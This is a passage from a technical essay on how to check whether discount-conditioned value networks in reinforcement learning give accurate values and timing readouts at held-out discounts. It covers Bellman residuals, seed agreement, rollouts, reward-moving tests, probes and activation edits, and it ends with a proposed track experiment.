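Fujimoto and colleagues compared a method that directly minimises the squared residual with an iterative method that trains towards a temporarily frozen copy of its own estimates. They tested both on simulated robots, using data from the policy being evaluated or from a noisy version that took a random action half the time. Value errors are percentages of the average true value.

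| Robot and data | Direct: squared residual | Direct: value error | Iterative: squared residual | Iterative: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, same policy | 0.96 | 3% | 39 | 3% |
| HalfCheetah, noisy | 0.09 | 50% | 144 | 25% |
| Humanoid, same policy | 1.11 | 6% | 46 | 2% |
| Humanoid, noisy | 0.07 | 63% | 484 | 10% |

On the noisy Humanoid data, the direct method had a squared residual thousands of times smaller but a value error six times larger. Missing transitions are part of the reason. If the data include a step from state A to state B but nothing from B onwards, a network can assign A any value and still satisfy the Bellman equation there by assigning B a matching value. A residual test should therefore use transitions from the policy itself and cover every state that policy visits.

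When the data came from the policy itself, the two kinds of error correlated strongly among networks trained by the same method. The residual is therefore more useful for comparing a held-out discount with trained discounts in one network than for ranking different designs. Multiplying each residual by τ before the comparison puts the discounts on a comparable scale.

Looking further ahead makes a shared bias easier to detect. If every value at γ = 0.99 is too high by c, the one-step residual has magnitude only 0.01c. Using 20 observed rewards and the estimate 20 steps later raises the residual to 0.18c. The identity behind Farebrother and colleagues' horizon-consistency loss gives 0.21c when it pairs γ = 0.99 with 0.95, but errors in the shorter-horizon predictions also affect that result.

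Random transitions can also make squared error rise steeply with γ, even when the network's values are exact. Suppose an agent moves with equal probability to a state that earns 1 at every step or to one that earns nothing. A perfect network has a residual of zero, but its squared errors on single transitions average 20 at γ = 0.9 and 2,450 at γ = 0.99. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives this excess as γ² times the variance of the next state's value.

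Sampling two independent next states from the same starting state removes the excess that random transitions add to the squared error, because the product of the two errors averages to the squared residual. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) points out that logged data can't supply such pairs. A simulator can supply them if it can restore a saved state and sample from it again.

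Averaging signed errors over groups of states also reduces the noise. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a reliability check that groups states with the same predicted value and requires the reward plus discounted next value to match that prediction on average. Errors can still cancel within a group. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) groups states by an estimate of the error instead. In all four settings tested, that estimate correlated more closely with the true error than the predicted value did. To check timing, states could be grouped by their readout, since a small early reward and a large late one can share a value at any single discount.

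Residuals can also guarantee that a readout is accurate, but only if they are very small. For a reward of 1 at delay 20, residuals below 0.001 in every state the policy visits keep the readout from γ = 0.9 and 0.99 within about 2.2 steps of the truth. With residuals of up to 0.01, the value error at γ = 0.99 could reach 1, which is more than the value itself, so the readout is no longer guaranteed to be accurate.

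### Different seeds and different inputs

If training determines the output at a held-out discount, networks that start from different random weights should agree there. If their outputs differ much more at the held-out discount than at nearby trained discounts in the same states, the random starting weights are affecting the output.

Agreement among copies trained from different seeds is weaker evidence, because they may all share a bias. Ten ReLU networks that receive only γ could all extrapolate along nearly the same straight line beyond γ = 0.99 and all be wrong. Changing the input from γ to τ exposes this bias, which changing only the seed would miss, because straight-line extrapolations in γ and in τ give very different values and readouts, as they did for the reward at delay 300.

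On Atari, Sherstan and colleagues found less variation across seeds when the network received both γ and τ, but this applies only within the trained range. Beyond that range, the same two inputs leave the network's extrapolation ambiguous, so low variation at trained timescales can't replace a measurement at the held-out timescale.

### Networks trained at the queried discount

Another check, which takes more compute, is to train a separate network at the discount in question and compare its values with the conditioned network's in the same states. This reveals errors that all the conditioned networks share because none of them was trained at that discount.

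The simplest comparison is with a network dedicated to the untrained discount. But that network differs from the conditioned one both in having trained on that discount and in not sharing weights with other discounts. Sharing helped at three of four timescales on the robot arm, so the dedicated network isn't necessarily the better reference. Comparing with a second conditioned network, trained with the missing discounts included, isolates the effect of leaving them out.

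Two networks that agree can still both be wrong. Both learn from the same transitions and inputs, so if the input omits the time left before control changes hands, both will give the same compromise value. Long-horizon values may also be so hard to learn that both networks fail in similar ways.

### Playing the future out

One can compare the network's output with the actual returns from rollouts, the repeated play from saved states that supplied the reference values for Centipede. This comparison works equally well at trained and held-out discounts.

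The number of rollouts varies widely in practice. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* used 1,500 rollouts for each of 100 points in a toy problem, 30 for each of 300 starting states in a customer-relations task, and a single recorded return for each of 500 states in a robot benchmark. The standard errors are about 3%, 18% and 100% of the standard deviation of individual returns. Single returns can still be used to rank networks over many states, because the noise adds the same amount to each network's expected squared error. They can't be used to check whether the readout in one state is right.

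Rollouts must also be long enough. Stopping after three timescales omits about 5% of the value of a steady reward, so a test at τ = 1,000 needs about 3,000 steps per rollout.

The recorded rewards also give the correct timing readout without any network, because the experimenter can apply either readout formula to them directly.

Rollouts are the best evidence that a readout matches the future, but they don't show why it matches. In a game where a reward is always about 30 steps away, a network that ignores its input and outputs the average curve will also match the rollouts. Testing whether the readout depends on the reward's timing requires changing that timing.

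### Moving a reward

If the corridor has only the prize, moving it from delay 50 to 60 should raise the readout by 10 steps. With several rewards, the right change can be surprising. In the first corridor, which also has a coin at delay 5, exact values give:

| Readout | Prize at 50 | Prize at 60 | Change (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at γ = 0.99 | 39.2 | 45.8 | +6.6 |
| Two discounts, 0.9 and 0.99 | 19.6 | 19.1 | −0.5 |

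The two-discount readout falls even though the prize comes later, because the more distant prize contributes less value and the coin makes up a larger share of the total. The experimenter therefore has to calculate how the particular readout should change, or use a single reward.

The experimenter can run the test by moving the reward in one of three ways. If the agent isn't shown the move, the readout should stay the same, because it depends on what the network has learned and not on the actual future. If the reward's position is visible in the state, showing the change to a frozen network tests whether it has learned how position relates to timing. Otherwise, the experimenter can move the reward and resume training at the original discounts only. The held-out discount is not trained directly, so its readout will shift by the right amount only if what the network learns at the other discounts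 carries over correctly.

Testing several moves of different sizes is better than testing one. Plotting the readout's change against the correct change gives a slope of 1 for an accurate network and 0 for one that ignores timing. Straight-line interpolation between γ = 0.90 and 0.95 gives neither slope, because each move of 10 steps shifts its lower readout by 12 or 13. Such an output contains real information about timing, but on a distorted scale.

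In experiments by Masset and colleagues, eight mice learned that four odours predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers decoded the expected delay from the responses of 50 dopamine neurons, each with its own estimated discount. As a control, they repeated the decoding as if all the neurons shared the average discount, and the results were worse. This supports the claim that the variety of discounts carried the timing information. A test of a value network could use the same control by giving the decoder values at only one discount.

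Changing the input can also show where an agent's timing comes from. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), an agent learned from video to act at fixed intervals. It still performed the task when the video was blank or constant, so it was no longer relying on visual markers. An agent like that could time its actions well even if its value network contained little about timing, or the reverse.

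The closest recent experiment on a value network is in Naderi, Akherati and Chen's *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026). They froze an agent after 10 billion steps of training in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and edited single features of its value network's input. In each test, they predicted which version of a state should have the higher value.

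| Edit | Predicted order | States or pairs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the diamond, the iron pickaxe or both | Highest with both present | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Remove the iron, the stone pickaxe or both | Highest with both present | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Make a ripe plant unripe | Lower when unripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Swap early and late inventories | Lower with the late inventory | 10,000 | 89.1% |

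A network that only associated diamonds with reward would have raised its value whether or not the agent had the pickaxe needed to collect one. The inventory result shows a cruder rule, in which the network treats a full inventory as a sign that most of the rewards are gone. That is usually true in normal play but may not be in an edited state. Edits can also create combinations that never occurred in training, so a strange response may reflect extrapolation. The study used one training seed and one discount, 0.99, and mostly tested the order of the values, not their size.

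Valuing the plant edit at a second discount would help distinguish a delayed reward from a less likely one. Eating a plant for the first time earns 1, and making the plant unripe lowered the value by 0.652 on average. If the agent were certain to eat the plant later, this drop would correspond to a 105-step wait, ignoring smaller effects on health. But the agent ate a plant in only about a fifth of episodes, so the drop could instead reflect a 65% chance of never eating this one. At γ = 0.9, a 105-step wait would lower the value by almost 1, while a 65% chance of never eating the plant would still lower it by 0.65.

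### Editing the network itself

None of these tests shows that the agent uses the information. To check that, researchers look inside the network, usually starting with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the network's internal activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, stresses that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it.

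Even the weaker claim needs controls. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which linear probes scored well on random control tasks because activations have so many dimensions. A probe for reward delay should therefore do much better than the same probe trained on shuffled delays, and better than one trained on the raw input.

A simple probe is often enough to read an expectation from a model's activations. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a linear probe used a language model's activations to estimate how likely the model was to succeed, with a correlation of 0.834. None of seven larger probes did better, which makes it less likely that the linear probe was doing the difficult part of the calculation itself.

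The next step is to change the activations and observe behaviour. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a language model would answer correctly, then switched off the 1% of a layer's units that mattered most to the probe. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Switching off random units left accuracy at 74.6%. In one layer, the intervention also hurt performance on other reasoning tasks but barely affected factual recall.

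The drop is large, but it doesn't establish that losing value information caused it, because damage to an important part of a network can ruin performance whatever that part represents. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen units may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

An edit is more convincing if it changes behaviour in the specific way the experimenter predicted. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes predicted from the agent's activations which way it would later move across each square. They then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. In each level, they added the probes' vectors to the activations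 to steer the agent towards the longer route.

After edits to the last of its three layers, the agent took the longer route to the solution in 98.8% of agent-route levels and 80.6% of box-route levels. After edits of similar size in random directions, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%, although the 27.8% figure varied widely between repeats. The agent still solved the puzzle, so the edits had changed its plan rather than simply damaging it.

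A timing version could use the earlier choice between a reward of 1 at delay 2 and a reward of 3 at delay 12. An agent acting on γ = 0.95 should choose the 3 as long as its delay is below 23.4 steps. The experimenter would train a probe for the larger reward's delay, then shift the activations along the probe's direction to add the equivalent of 5, 10, 15 or 20 steps. If the agent acts on this information, it should still choose the 3 after shifts of 5 and 10 steps but switch to the 1 after shifts of 15 and 20. Shifts in random directions, and shifts that alter only the decoded reward size, would serve as controls.

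If an edit changes the readout but not the agent's choice, the readout may still be a genuine learned prediction that the policy doesn't use. The agent might also have a second copy of the information that the edit missed, so an unchanged choice is weaker evidence than a choice that flips as predicted.

### One experiment for most of the question

A single experiment could measure interpolation, extrapolation, value and timing. The task is a set of straight tracks, each with one or two visible rewards. Reward sizes run from 1 to 10 and delays from 1 to 1,000 steps, spaced by a constant ratio. The agent always walks forward, so the values at every discount describe the same behaviour, and the experimenter can calculate all the true values and readouts. Test tracks use combinations of size and delay that never appeared in training.

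| Network | Timescales in training (steps) | Held-out test pair (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 to 1,000 | None |
| Middle band missing | 1 to 20 and 50 to 1,000 | 25 and 40 |
| Long end missing | 1 to 100 | 200 and 500 |

All three networks train for the same number of updates, with timescales drawn uniformly on a log scale. Training each network with ten seeds for each of three inputs (γ, τ, and both) takes 90 runs, which is feasible for small networks.

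The value score is the mean squared error at a test discount divided by the variance of the true values across states. A perfect network scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. The timing score is the median error of the two-discount readout, as a percentage of the readout from exact values. A separate count records the states where a negative or zero value leaves no readout at all. For each test pair, the experimenter compares the scores with the control's:

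| Value score | Timing score | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The network generalises correctly to the missing discounts |
| Similar | Worse | Small value errors differ between the two discounts |
| Worse | Similar | Both values are wrong by about the same factor |
| Worse | Worse | Training did not determine the output there |

The middle-band network should also be compared with linear interpolation, in log V against log γ, between its own outputs at τ = 20 and τ = 50. If its direct outputs inside the gap are no better than the interpolated values, there is no reason to query it there.

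At long horizons, the experimenter should score near and distant rewards separately, as in the proposed Centipede test, to distinguish poor extrapolation from a lack of information in the trained values. Moving the visible rewards in the frozen networks' input would show whether each held-out readout shifts by the correct number of steps.

The derivations in earlier sections predict that the middle-band network will come close to the control on value but fall further behind on timing. They also predict that the long-end network will do badly on both, with errors that depend on whether it receives γ, τ or both. If the long-end network's readouts at 200 and 500 steps instead matched the control's under all three input conditions, that would be strong evidence against presuming that outputs beyond the trained range are artefacts.
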